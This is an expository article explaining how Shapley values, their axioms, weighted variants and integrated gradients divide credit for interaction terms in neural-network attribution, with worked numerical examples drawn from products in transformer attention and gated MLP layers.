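# Shapley values and the axioms for splitting interaction terms in neural networks

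## What is an interaction term, and why must credit for it be split?

A neural network is a function that passes numbers through a series of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. An attribution method explains a single output by giving each input, or each internal component, a score for its share in that output. Shapley values and integrated gradients are two of the best-known attribution methods. Both began as answers to the economic question of how to share a joint cost among the people who incur it, and both rest on axioms, which are general conditions that a fair division should meet. The parts of a network often produce an effect together. A list with one score per part has no entry for a joint effect, so some rule has to divide it among the parts.

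### Attribution, baseline and circuit

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes attribution as distributing a model's prediction score over its inputs. If a network rates the sentiment of a paragraph, for example, attribution gives each word a number for its influence on the rating. These numbers show which words mattered, but not how the model combined them.

A feature's share in the output only makes sense against a point of comparison. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) therefore defines an attribution method as a function of the network, the actual input and a baseline, a second set of input values that represents the features being absent. The scores explain the change in output from the baseline to the actual input. For images, researchers first proposed a black picture as the baseline, with every pixel at zero. *Explaining by Removing*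 (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 explanation methods into one framework. To make a feature absent, some of these methods put in a neutral value, some average over values drawn from a distribution, and some train a separate model for each subset of features.

Researchers also use attribution inside a network to look for circuits. A circuit is the subset of components and connections that accounts for one behaviour, such as completing "The capital of France is" correctly. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe the standard experiment, activation patching, in *CircuitKIT*, a software library for circuit research. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, overwrites one component's activation with the value it takes on a contrasting prompt ("The capital of Italy is"), and measures how much the output changes. The activation from the contrasting prompt serves as that component's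 baseline. To check a finished circuit, the researcher replaces everything outside it with zeros, average values or values from other prompts, and tests whether the behaviour remains. Seth and colleagues warn that the choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

### An example with one joint term

Take a function of two inputs, f = 2a + 3b + 4ab, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero for each. Four evaluations cover every combination of "present" and "absent":

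| a | b | f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |

The change to explain is 9. Switching on a alone produces 2, and switching on b alone produces 3. The remaining 4 appears only when both are on.

Leave-one-out scores an input by removing it and measuring how much the output drops. Researchers often compare other methods against it. Removing a takes the output from 9 to 3, a score of 6, and removing b takes it from 9 to 2, a score of 7. The scores sum to 13, which is 4 more than the original output of 9, because removing either input also removes the term 4ab, so both scores count it.

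Another procedure instead adds each input alone to the baseline. The scores are then 2 and 3, which sum to 5 and leave out the joint 4. Covert and colleagues find both procedures in use and observe that each neglects complex interactions, since each measures an input's effect in only one setting, either with all other inputs present or with all of them absent.

Longer products make the double counting worse. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the product of three inputs with values 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. Setting any one of them to zero brings the output to zero, so each input scores 24 and the total is 72, three times the actual change in output. If all three inputs start at zero instead, adding any one alone leaves the output at zero.

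Removal can also give too little credit. Suppose the function returns the larger of a and b. When both are 1, the output is 1, and removing either input leaves it unchanged. Both inputs therefore score zero, even though together they raised the output from 0 to 1. Scoring each input by adding it alone gives too much credit, because each scores 1 and the total is 2, while the output rose by only 1.

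What both procedures mishandle is the interaction term, the part of an output change that appears only when two or more components are all away from their baseline. For two inputs, it is what remains after subtracting the solo effects:

f(a, b) − f(a, 0) − f(0, b) + f(0, 0)

In the running example this is 9 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 4. For the larger-of-two function it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so an interaction term can be negative, and it can arise without any multiplication in the formula. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the subtraction to groups of any size, so that each group keeps only the effect that its smaller groups don't account for. One of their illustrations is the function 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₁x₃ − 15, with all inputs at 1 and a zero baseline. A breakdown that covers groups as well as single inputs might list 2 for x₁, −3 for x₂ and 1 for x₁ and x₃ together, with −15 as a constant. Because x₃ has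 no effect on its own, any credit it receives must come from the joint term.

Negation is the clearest example of an interaction in language. The word "not" changes what "good" contributes to a sentiment score. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* treats this as a test of the network, which needs fixing if no interaction shows up between a negation and the words around it. In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) describe interaction more generally as a contextual dependence between features that jointly affect a prediction.

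The size of an interaction term depends on the baseline as well as on the function. If the baseline in the example moves from zero to one half for both inputs, the output at the baseline becomes 3.5 and the change to explain becomes 5.5. The same subtraction then gives solo effects of 2 and 2.5. The joint term is 1 relative to this baseline, compared with 4 relative to the zero baseline, although the function and the input have not changed.

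### Where a transformer multiplies

A transformer is the type of network behind current language models. It represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector (a list of numbers) and outputs a logit (a raw score) for every candidate next token. Many attribution methods for transformers aim to decompose one logit additively. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines this as assigning each component a contribution so that the contributions sum to the logit.

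The decomposition is easy where the network only adds. In 2a + 3b, the contributions are 2 and 3. Much of a transformer is additive in this way. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer's backbone as a residual stream, a running total for each token to which every layer adds its output. The final logits are a linear function of that total, apart from one rescaling step, so one can read off each layer's contribution to them directly. This account is cleanest for the paper's small models, which have no MLP layers, and the analysis also sets normalisation aside. The layers of a full-size model contain products in at least four places.

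An attention head moves information from one token to another by computing a value vector for every token it can attend to, multiplying each vector by an attention weight, and adding up the results. Both the weight and the value depend on the text, so neither is a fixed coefficient of the other.

An attention head computes its weights by comparing a query vector, computed from the token that receives information, with a key vector computed from each token that might supply it. The head multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the products, which gives one number per pair of tokens. The softmax function then turns these numbers into weights that add up to 1.

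**Gated MLP layers.** An MLP layer transforms each token's vector separately. In the gated version, which the Llama models and many others use, the layer computes two lists of numbers from the same vector and multiplies them entry by entry, so one list (the gate) scales the other.

**Normalisation.** A normalisation layer divides a token's vector by a measure of the vector's size, which keeps the numbers in a workable range. The divisor depends on every entry, so a component that adds a large amount to the vector also shrinks every other component's contribution.

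Consider the first of these with numbers. On the contrasting prompt, an attention weight is 0.2 and one entry of the value vector is 1. On the clean prompt the weight is 0.8 and the value is 3. Their product rises from 0.2 to 2.4, a change of 2.2. Raising the weight alone would have added 0.6, and raising the value alone would have added 0.4. The other 1.2, more than half of the change, needs both. In general, with w₀ and v₀ for the baseline weight and value,

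wv − w₀v₀ = (w − w₀)v₀ + w₀(v − v₀) + (w − w₀)(v − v₀)

and the last term on the right is the interaction. If the baseline is zero for both factors, the first two terms vanish and the whole product is interaction.

A method that works backward from the logit, layer by layer, must split the credit that reaches such a product between its two factors. If the contributions are to sum to the logit, all of the credit has to be assigned, but the formula w × v doesn't determine each factor's share. Arras and colleagues explain that researchers who adapted one such method, layer-wise relevance propagation (the LRP of the title above), to transformers had to design new rules for this purpose, at the products and at the normalisation layers. At attention products, one rule gives all the credit to the value and another gives each factor half. Seth and colleagues list their library's way of splitting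 the cross-term in gated MLPs as an approximation.

How credit is split can change which components look important. If all the credit goes to the value, any upstream component that acts only through the query or key gets none. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) point out in *Circuit Fingerprints* that a head with little direct effect on the output can still matter a great deal if a later head produces most of the effect and depends on the earlier one for its queries or keys. A circuit search that traces credit backward only through values can miss such a head.

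### The network as a cooperative game

To apply the theory of cost sharing to a network, we describe the network as a cooperative game. Such a game consists of a set of players and a function that assigns a number, called the worth, to every coalition (subset of players). Covert and colleagues give the example of employees and the profit that each possible group of them would make by working together. For a network, the players are usually the input features, and the worth of a coalition is by convention the model's prediction when only those features are present (*TT-FSI*, 2026). With a fixed baseline, we run the network with the coalition's features at their actual values and the others at baseline, then subtract the output when all features are at baseline, so that the empty coalition has worth zero.

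The table above is such a game, with players a and b and coalitions worth 0, 2, 3 and 9. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the worth it adds by joining. For a, this is 2 if it joins the empty coalition and 6 if it joins b. Adding and removing gave these same two scores, so each procedure measured one of a's marginal contributions in the same game.

Players can be a network's own units instead of its inputs, as in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025). Saurez and colleagues treat an attention head as a game with three players: its query, its key and its value. For each of the 2³ = 8 coalitions, they run the head with the coalition's members taken from the clean prompt and the rest from the contrasting prompt, and measure how strongly the head's output points in the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one. The three players' scores sum to the difference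 in this measurement between the all-clean run and the all-contrasting run.

This translation requires evaluating the function for every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each added player. Twenty players already require more than a million evaluations, so in practice researchers sample coalitions or approximate. The translation also discards information about how the function behaves between the two settings of each player. If 4a²b³ replaced 4ab in the example, all four worths would stay the same at these input values, so a method that uses only the game could not distinguish the two functions.

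*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) defines an allocation as a payoff for each player, and calls it efficient if the payoffs add up to the worth of the full coalition minus that of the empty one. Efficiency rules out 6 and 7, as well as 2 and 3, because neither pair adds up to 9, but it allows many other divisions. If each input keeps its solo effect and a also gets some amount s of the joint term, then a receives 2 + s and b receives 7 − s, which add up to 9 for any s. Splitting the joint term equally gives 4 and 5. Switching a on first and crediting each input with the rise it causes gives 2 and 7, while the opposite order gives 6 and 3. Dividing the 4 in proportion to the solo effects gives 3.6 and 5.4. The function is already known exactly, so choosing among these divisions requires some justification other than further measurement of the network.

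## Why do Shapley's axioms force an equal split?

In the running example, four axioms single out one division of the 9, giving 4 to a and 5 to b. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published them in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. Game theory assumes that players can evaluate any prospect they might face. Shapley wanted this to include the prospect of playing a game, so he needed a number for what taking part is worth to each player. He inherited three assumptions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory: players measure payoffs on an objective scale and can transfer them to one another, players cooperate, and the list of coalition worths represents the game adequately. The last assumption becomes important when the "players" are parts of a network.

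### The four axioms and the averaging formula

Let N be the set of n players and v(S) the worth of coalition S, with v(∅) = 0. A value is a rule that assigns a number φᵢ(v) to each player i in every game v. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives Shapley's conditions in words. In symbols they are:

- Efficiency: the numbers φᵢ(v) add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
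- Dummy: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- Additivity: φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) for any two games v and w with the same players, where v + w is the game whose worths are the sums of theirs.

Shapley himself used only three axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics reproduces under *Shapley value*. One combines efficiency and dummy by requiring the members of a group T to share exactly v(T) if players outside T never change any coalition's worth. His symmetry axiom requires that relabelling the players relabels the payoffs in the same way. Two interchangeable players therefore receive equal amounts, because swapping their labels leaves the game unchanged.

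Shapley proved that exactly one value meets all the conditions:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The formula can be read as players entering a room one at a time in random order, each collecting the worth it adds on arrival. In |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of the n! possible orders, the members of S arrive before i and everyone else after, so the fraction is the chance that i finds exactly S in the room. Shapley later described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random" in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967).

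None of the axioms refers to orders or averages, and only the dummy axiom involves anything close to a marginal contribution. Serrano calls this the most surprising thing about the theorem.

### Cutting a game into joint terms

The proof first takes the game apart. The economist John Harsanyi described a procedure for this in 1959, which Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, recount. Each player first collects what it is worth alone. Every pair then pays out whatever part of its worth the two have not yet collected, then every trio does so, and so on up to the full set. The amount that coalition T still has to pay out when its turn comes is its dividend:

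d(T) = v(T) − (the sum of d(R) over all smaller coalitions R inside T)

In the running example d(a) = 2, d(b) = 3 and d(ab) = 9 − 2 − 3 = 4, so the dividend of a pair is the interaction term from before. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compute the same quantity in one step, as an alternating sum of worths (the Möbius transform). For three players this is

d(abc) = v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c)

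The second ingredient is the unanimity game u_T. A coalition has worth 1 in this game if it contains every member of T, and worth 0 otherwise. It is the simplest possible joint effect, where nothing happens until the whole group is present. Every game is a sum of such games, each multiplied by a dividend:

v = Σ d(T) u_T

To check this, we can evaluate the right-hand side at any coalition S. Each game u_T with T inside S contributes its dividend, and the others contribute zero. The total is d(S) plus the dividends of all smaller coalitions inside S, which equals v(S) by the definition of d(S). In the running example, the sum is 2u_a + 3u_b + 4u_ab, which matches 2a + 3b + 4ab term by term because both inputs are 1.

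### The proof

Suppose a value φ satisfies all four axioms. The lecture notes *The Shapley value* apply the axioms one at a time to work out how φ divides a single piece c·u_T, where c is any number, positive or negative.

In this game, a coalition's worth depends only on whether it contains all of T, so adding a player outside T never changes it. Every player outside T therefore receives 0 under the dummy axiom.

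Let i and j be two members of T, and let S be any coalition that contains neither. S ∪ {i} lacks j, and S ∪ {j} lacks i, so both have worth 0. Since their worths are equal for every such S, i and j receive the same amount by the symmetry axiom. This holds for every pair in T, so all members of T receive the same amount.

By efficiency, these amounts add up to c, the worth of the full set, so each of the |T| members gets c/|T|.

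Additivity then lets us sum over the pieces:

φᵢ(v) = Σ d(T)/|T|, over all groups T that contain i

Each group splits its dividend equally among its members, and each player receives the sum of its shares. Any value that meets the axioms must follow this formula, so at most one such value exists.

It remains to show that some rule satisfies all four axioms, and the averaging formula does. In any one order of arrival, a player's contribution is the change in the group's worth when they join, so the contributions add up to v(N). A dummy player contributes nothing in any order. A player's contribution in a sum of two games is the sum of their contributions in each. If players i and j are interchangeable, i contributes in each order what j contributes in the order with their places swapped, so their averages are equal. The averaging formula must therefore give the same values as the dividend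 formula. In the game c·u_T, for example, the last member of T to arrive receives all of c. Each member is last equally often over all orders, so each receives c/|T| on average.

*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms force a unique split even if we impose them only on the subgames of v and on sums and differences of those subgames. A subgame is the original game with some players permanently absent, which for a network means freezing some inputs at baseline. In the running example, 4u_ab is the full game minus the game with b frozen minus the game with a frozen. We can build every game the proof needs from the network in this way, so a researcher who wants to explain only one output of one network doesn't have to assume the axioms for every possible game on N.

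### Worked examples

With dividends of 2 for a, 3 for b and 4 for the pair, a receives 2 + 4/2 = 4 and b receives 3 + 4/2 = 5. Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives the same split, since a and b receive 2 and 7 when a arrives first, and 6 and 3 when b arrives first.

For the function that returns the larger of two inputs, the dividends are 1, 1 and −1, so each input receives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. For the attention product that rose from 0.2 to 2.4, the weight receives 0.6 + 1.2/2 = 1.2 and the value receives 0.4 + 1.2/2 = 1.0.

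*The Shapley value* includes a three-player game in which single players are worth nothing, the pairs are worth 90, 80 and 70, and all three together are worth 120. The function 90ab + 80ac + 70bc − 120abc produces this game when the inputs are 1 and the baseline is zero. Each pair's dividend equals its worth because single players are worth nothing. The trio's dividend is 120 − 240 = −120, so whichever player joins last adds 120 less than the sum of its two pair dividends.

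| Group | Dividend | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 90 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| a, c | 80 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| b, c | 70 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| a, b, c | −120 | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Total | 120 | 45 | 40 | 35 |

The lecture notes get 45, 40 and 35 by averaging what each player adds over the six orders. (In the order a, b, c, for instance, the players add 0, 90 and 30.) Players a and b get 85 between them, although they produce 90 without c. Real players might reject this division, and the notes use the example to show that a Shapley division may not be acceptable to every coalition. Inputs to a network can't reject a division, but the scores of a group of inputs still need not add up to what the group does on its own.

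### Dropping dummy or efficiency

*The Shapley value* notes that dropping any one of the axioms allows values other than Shapley's. If we drop the dummy axiom, we can divide the whole output change equally among all players, which is still efficient, symmetric and additive. In the running example, each input would receive 4.5. If we added a third input that the network ignores, each of the three would receive 3.

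If we drop efficiency, one alternative is the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power. It also averages a player's marginal contributions, but it weights every coalition of the other players equally, whereas Shapley weights every order equally. This is the same as tossing a fair coin for each other player to decide whether that player is present. A member of T adds c to the worth of c·u_T only if all the other |T| − 1 members are present, which happens with probability 1/2^(|T|−1). In a pair, each member receives 1/2 of the joint term, as under Shapley, so the running example again gives 4 and 5. In a trio, each member receives 1/4 instead of Shapley's 1/3, which leaves a quarter of the term unassigned.

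Leave-one-out and adding each input alone also satisfy dummy, symmetry and additivity. The table compares the four methods on an example from You et al., the product of 2, 3 and 4. With a zero baseline, the whole output of 24 is a single three-way term.

| Method | Member's share of a two-way term | Member's share of a three-way term | Score of each factor in 2 × 3 × 4 | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
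| Adding alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 24 | 72 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/4 | 6 | 18 |
| Shapley | 1/2 | 1/3 | 8 | 24 |

The Banzhaf scores can also sum to more than the total. In the game with pairs worth 90, 80 and 70, the scores are 55, 50 and 45. They sum to 150 instead of 120 because they include only three quarters of the negative term.

Multiplying the Banzhaf scores by 120/150 would bring the total back to 120 and give 44, 40 and 36. But the correction factor depends on the game, which breaks additivity. The pairs' terms alone need no correction and give 85, 80 and 75. The three-way term alone gives each player −30, which the correction turns into −40. The two parts add up to 45, 40 and 35, not 44, 40 and 36.

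### Dropping additivity, and Young's theorem

The proportional split of the joint term, which gave 3.6 and 5.4, also is not additive. It is efficient, gives nothing to an input without effect, and gives equal amounts to interchangeable inputs, provided we split the joint term equally when neither input has a solo effect. But if we apply it separately to 2a + 3b and to 4ab, the first part gives 2 and 3 and the second gives 2 and 2. The totals are then 4 and 5 instead of 3.6 and 5.4.

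The comparison also shows how much Shapley's proof depends on additivity. Alone, a produces 2 and b produces 3, so they are not interchangeable in the full game, and the symmetry axiom by itself doesn't apply to them. It applies only after additivity lets us treat 4ab as a separate game, in which neither input produces anything without the other.

Additivity is also the hardest of the four axioms to defend as fair. Serrano regards it as a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple. According to the lecture notes, the axiom is reasonable when two games are the costs of separate services, because the bill for both should be the sum of the two bills, but when nothing is known about the games, it wrongly takes for granted that they do not affect each other. Apart from the rescaling step, a transformer's logit is a sum of layer outputs, which resembles a bill for separate services.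 But the proof uses a finer division than layers, isolating terms such as 4ab by subtraction, and a network need not compute these terms in separate places.

H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that the result doesn't depend on additivity. As Serrano reports, Young replaced both additivity and dummy with a condition called marginality: if a player's marginal contributions are the same in two games, its payoff must be the same in both. The Shapley value is also the only solution that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and marginality. Marginality is easier to motivate than additivity because paying people according to what they add has a long tradition in economics. Additivity follows from Young's axioms, just as marginality follows from Shapley's.

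In the running example, 2a + 3b + 4ab, player a adds 2 when it joins the empty coalition and 6 when it joins b. Deleting the term 3b changes neither number, so a must receive the same payoff in the smaller game 2a + 4ab. In that smaller game, b adds 0 alone and 4 after a, as it would in 4ab, so b must receive the same payoff in those two games. Symmetry and efficiency give each player 2 in 4ab, so b also receives 2 in 2a + 4ab, and a receives the remaining 4 of the total of 6. Player a therefore receives 4 in the full game too, and efficiency leaves b the other 5 of the total of 9.

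The same steps work for any game. Deleting a joint term doesn't change the payoff of a player outside it. Players who belong to every term are interchangeable, so they receive equal shares, and efficiency determines the amount once we know what everyone else receives. The proportional split fails marginality because player a receives 3.6 in the full game but all 6 in the game 2a + 4ab.

Young's route removes the doubts about additivity, but the equal split of 4ab still enters through symmetry.

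### Unequal weights

Kalai and Samet consider two players who earn one unit of profit together and nothing apart. The Shapley value gives each of them half. Kalai and Samet find this unrealistic in many applications, because the project may require more effort from one player or one player may represent a larger constituency. Shapley had proposed a remedy in 1953, in which each player has a fixed positive weight and the members of a group divide its dividend in proportion to their weights. With weights of 3 for a and 1 for b, the joint dividend of 4 splits into 3 for a and 1 for b, bringing their totals to 5 and 4. These weighted Shapley values satisfy efficiency, dummy and additivity.

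Weighted values are also averages over orders, but the orders are no longer equally likely. Kalai and Samet build each order from the last place to the first. At each step, a remaining player's chance of being placed next is that player's weight divided by the remaining players' total weight. If a has weight 3 and the other player has weight 1, a arrives last three quarters of the time and receives 6. It arrives first the other quarter of the time and receives 2, so it receives 5 on average.

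Kalai and Samet also allow a player to have a weight of zero. Such a player receives nothing from a joint term that it shares with a player of positive weight. If we treat the product of an attention weight and a value as a game with a zero baseline, and give the attention weight a Kalai-Samet weight of zero, the value receives all the credit. One of the relevance-propagation rules that Arras and colleagues describe divides the credit in the same way.

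Dropping symmetry without replacing it allows even more ways to split. The other three axioms hold as long as the shares within each group add up to 1, and the pattern of shares can differ from group to group. To restore a single set of weights, Kalai and Samet add two conditions. Positivity requires that nobody receives a negative payoff in a game where extra players never lower a coalition's worth. Partnership applies to groups whose members contribute nothing unless all of them are present. The members must divide the group's total payoff as they would if they were bargaining over that amount alone. Casajus (2019), in *Relaxations of symmetry and the weighted Shapley values*, points out that neither condition is a weaker form of symmetry, and proposes weaker forms that can replace them.

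None of these axioms specifies particular weights. Kalai and Samet suggest basing them on bargaining ability, patience or past experience. A gate or an attention weight has none of these, so an unequal split inside a network needs another justification, such as the different roles of the two factors.

Equal weights can also be justified without assuming symmetry. We can describe any game by losses instead of gains, defining a coalition's worth as the amount the output drops when its members leave. Kalai and Samet call this the dual game. In the running example, a is worth 6 in the dual, b is worth 7 and both together are worth 9, so the dividend of the pair is 9 − 6 − 7 = −4. An equal split gives 6 − 2 = 4 and 7 − 2 = 5, the same scores as before. Weights of 3 and 1 give 6 − 3 = 3 and 7 − 1 = 6, whereas they gave 5 and 4 in the original game. Kalai and Samet prove that the two families of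 weighted values, one for gains and one for losses, have essentially only the ordinary Shapley value in common. They use this result to characterise the Shapley value without the symmetry axiom. Researchers therefore have a reason to split equally if they want scores that don't depend on whether the experiment adds or removes components.

### What the equality rests on

Serrano's examples include a parliament of 100 seats where a bill needs 51 votes. Two parties have 46 seats each, a third has 5, and three more have 1 each. Any two of the three largest parties can pass a bill together, but none of them can pass one with only the one-seat parties. The Shapley value gives one third to each of the three largest parties and nothing to the others. The party with 5 seats gets as much as a party with 46 because the value depends only on which coalitions win, not on how many seats they hold. This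 is sensible as a measure of voting power, since the extra 41 seats don't let a party win in any situation where 5 wouldn't.

A product is split equally for the same reason. When a and b each go from 0 to 1, the game for 4ab has four worths, which are 0 for the empty coalition, 0 for a alone, 0 for b alone and 4 for both. Swapping a and b leaves these worths unchanged, so each receives 2. Any other function with the same four worths, such as 4a²b³, is split the same way. If all factors start from zero, the factors of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 each receive 8. Likewise, an attention weight of 0.8 and a value of 3 each receive 1.2 of their product, 2.4, although the weight only scales what the value supplies.

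Running the network can't establish that 2 of the joint 4 belongs to a. That number comes from describing the network only by which inputs are present and requiring equal credit for inputs that are interchangeable under that description. Writing about economics, Kalai and Samet state explicitly that symmetry assumes the players are alike in every respect the game leaves out. This may be false for two factors in a network, and whether the difference should affect their credit depends on the explanation's purpose. A rule that also uses the function's values between baseline and input can split the same joint term unequally, as the Aumann–Shapley value does when the two factors are raised to different powers.

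## How do Aumann–Shapley and integrated gradients divide an interaction?

The Shapley value treats each player as either in or out, so in a neural network it uses only the outputs computed with each input at its baseline or its actual value. An activation, an attention weight or the brightness of a pixel can also take any value in between. In 1974 Shapley and the mathematician Robert Aumann published *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, which extends the Shapley value to games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. Economists used the result as a rule for sharing costs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applied the same rule to neural networks under the name integrated gradients (IG).

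### From players to quantities

Suppose a huge crowd enters a room in random order. Once a fraction t of the crowd is inside, the room has almost the same mix of people as the whole crowd. If two fifths of the crowd are engineers, about two fifths of the people inside are too. With a continuum of players the match is exact, and *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (2023) calls the group inside a perfect sampling of the players. Each new player therefore joins a scaled-down copy of the full crowd, and the player's value is their marginal effect averaged over all t from 0 to 1. A coalition of all the engineers and nobody else, which would count in a small game, has no weight here.

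In cost sharing, the small players are units of demand. A factory makes *a* units for one customer and *b* units for another, at a cost that depends on both amounts. The Aumann–Shapley rule charges each customer a price per unit equal to the average marginal cost of that customer's units as both orders grow in proportion from zero to full size.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example where the output is (a + b)³, with a = 5 and b = 1. If the output is the cost of making a units for one customer and b units for another, the total is 216. Every unit adds to the same sum, so under Aumann–Shapley both customers pay 36 per unit, or 180 and 36 in total. Under the ordinary Shapley value, with the two customers as players, they pay 170 and 46. The small customer adds 1 when it comes first and 216 − 125 = 91 when it comes second, which averages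 to 46. It therefore pays 46 for its one unit while the large customer pays 34 per unit, although the units are interchangeable.

### The formula, and why the scores add up

For a network F, an input x and a baseline x′, the IG score of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes with xᵢ when the other inputs stay fixed. The point x′ + t(x − x′) is a fraction t of the way along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. IG averages the rate over this line and multiplies the average by the change in xᵢ from baseline to input. If x′ = 0 and F is a cost, this product is the price per unit times the number of units.

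A simpler method uses only the output's rate of change at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues show that it fails for f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the rate is zero, so the simpler method gives x no credit, even though x alone caused the output to change. On the path from 0 to 2, the rate is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2 and IG gives x a credit of 2 × 1/2 = 1.

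The scores add up to the whole change in output because of the fundamental theorem for line integrals. Let g(t) be the output at the point a fraction t of the way along the line. By the chain rule,

g′(t) = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′))

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the IG scores. IG therefore satisfies efficiency, which machine-learning papers call completeness. The proof works for any smooth path with the same endpoints if we replace (xᵢ − xᵢ′) with the rate at which the i-th coordinate changes along the path. Each such path gives its own efficient attribution method, called a path method.

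Programs approximate the integral by averaging over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, and they recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in output. For f = ab at (3, 2) with a zero baseline, the exact score for each input is 3, and their approximation gives 3.15 with 20 points and 3.01 with 300.

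### Where the half of a product comes from

The 3 is half of the output, 6. For a product with a zero baseline, the rate at which the output responds to a is simply the current value of b, which is tb at the point t. So

IG for a = a ∫₀¹ tb dt = ab ∫₀¹ t dt = ab/2

The score for b is the same. At the start of the path, changing a has no effect because b is zero. The effect grows steadily until b reaches its full value, so its average is b/2. The 1/2 is the integral of t from 0 to 1. The choice of path produces the equal split, without a separate rule requiring it.

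We can draw this as a rectangle of width 3 and height 2, with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical. For f = ab, any path from the lower left corner to the upper right divides the rectangle's area of 6 into a's credit below the path and b's credit above it. The straight line cuts the rectangle in half, so a and b receive 3 each. If a moves first, the path runs along the bottom and right edges with no area below it, so b receives all 6, while a receives all 6 if b moves first. Along the curve b = 2(a/3)², where b lags behind a, a receives 2 and b receives 4.

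The Shapley value averages the two paths along the edges, so it also gives 3 and 3. With n inputs there are n! such paths, one for each order of arrival. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) extends the argument about areas to sums of two-way products with any number of inputs. It uses Stokes' theorem, which converts the difference between two path integrals into an integral over the surface between the paths. Each order of arrival has a reverse order whose path encloses the same area on the other side of the straight line, so the differences cancel.

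### Owen's extension

The two methods agree on longer products too, and a construction by the game theorist Guillermo Owen from 1972 explains why. Take any game v, and let each player i join independently with probability pᵢ. The expected worth of the resulting coalition is

V(p) = Σ v(S) × (the product of pᵢ over members of S) × (the product of 1 − pᵢ over everyone else)

where the sum runs over all coalitions S. This is the multilinear extension of the game. "Multilinear" means that V is linear in each pᵢ when the other probabilities stay fixed. When every probability is 0 or 1, V equals the worth of the corresponding coalition.

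The formula becomes shorter with dividends. A group T contributes its dividend d(T) exactly when all its members are present, so

V(p) = Σ d(T) × (the product of pᵢ over members of T)

For the running example this is 2p + 3q + 4pq, with p for a and q for b.

Applied to V, the Aumann–Shapley rule raises all the probabilities together from 0 to 1 and integrates the derivative with respect to each player. When every probability is t, the derivative with respect to player i is the sum of d(T) × t^(|T|−1) over the groups T that contain i. The integral of t^(|T|−1) from 0 to 1 is 1/|T|, so player i receives Σ d(T)/|T|, which is the Shapley value in its dividend form. Each player therefore gets 1/2 of a pair's dividend and 1/3 of a trio's. *DU-Shapley* (2023) describes the same result as a sampling procedure that draws t at random between 0 and 1, includes each other player with probability t, and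 records what player i adds. The average over many draws approaches the Shapley value.

IG works on the network's own function F rather than on V. If F is linear in each input separately, as 2a + 3b + 4ab is, it stays linear when we measure each input by the fraction of the way it has moved from its baseline to its actual value. At the corners, where every fraction is 0 or 1, F equals the worth of the corresponding coalition plus the baseline output. *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that only one multilinear function fits a given set of corner values, because linearity in each variable determines all the values between the corners. F minus its baseline output is therefore Owen's extension of its own game, so IG on F equals the Shapley value for every input and every baseline.

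*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm that buys a good abroad. Its spending is the product of the amount, the price in foreign currency and the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which sum to 130.5, although spending rose by only 86. The straight-line integral attributes about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which sum to 86. Averaging each variable's contribution over the six orders in which the changes could happen gives the same three numbers.

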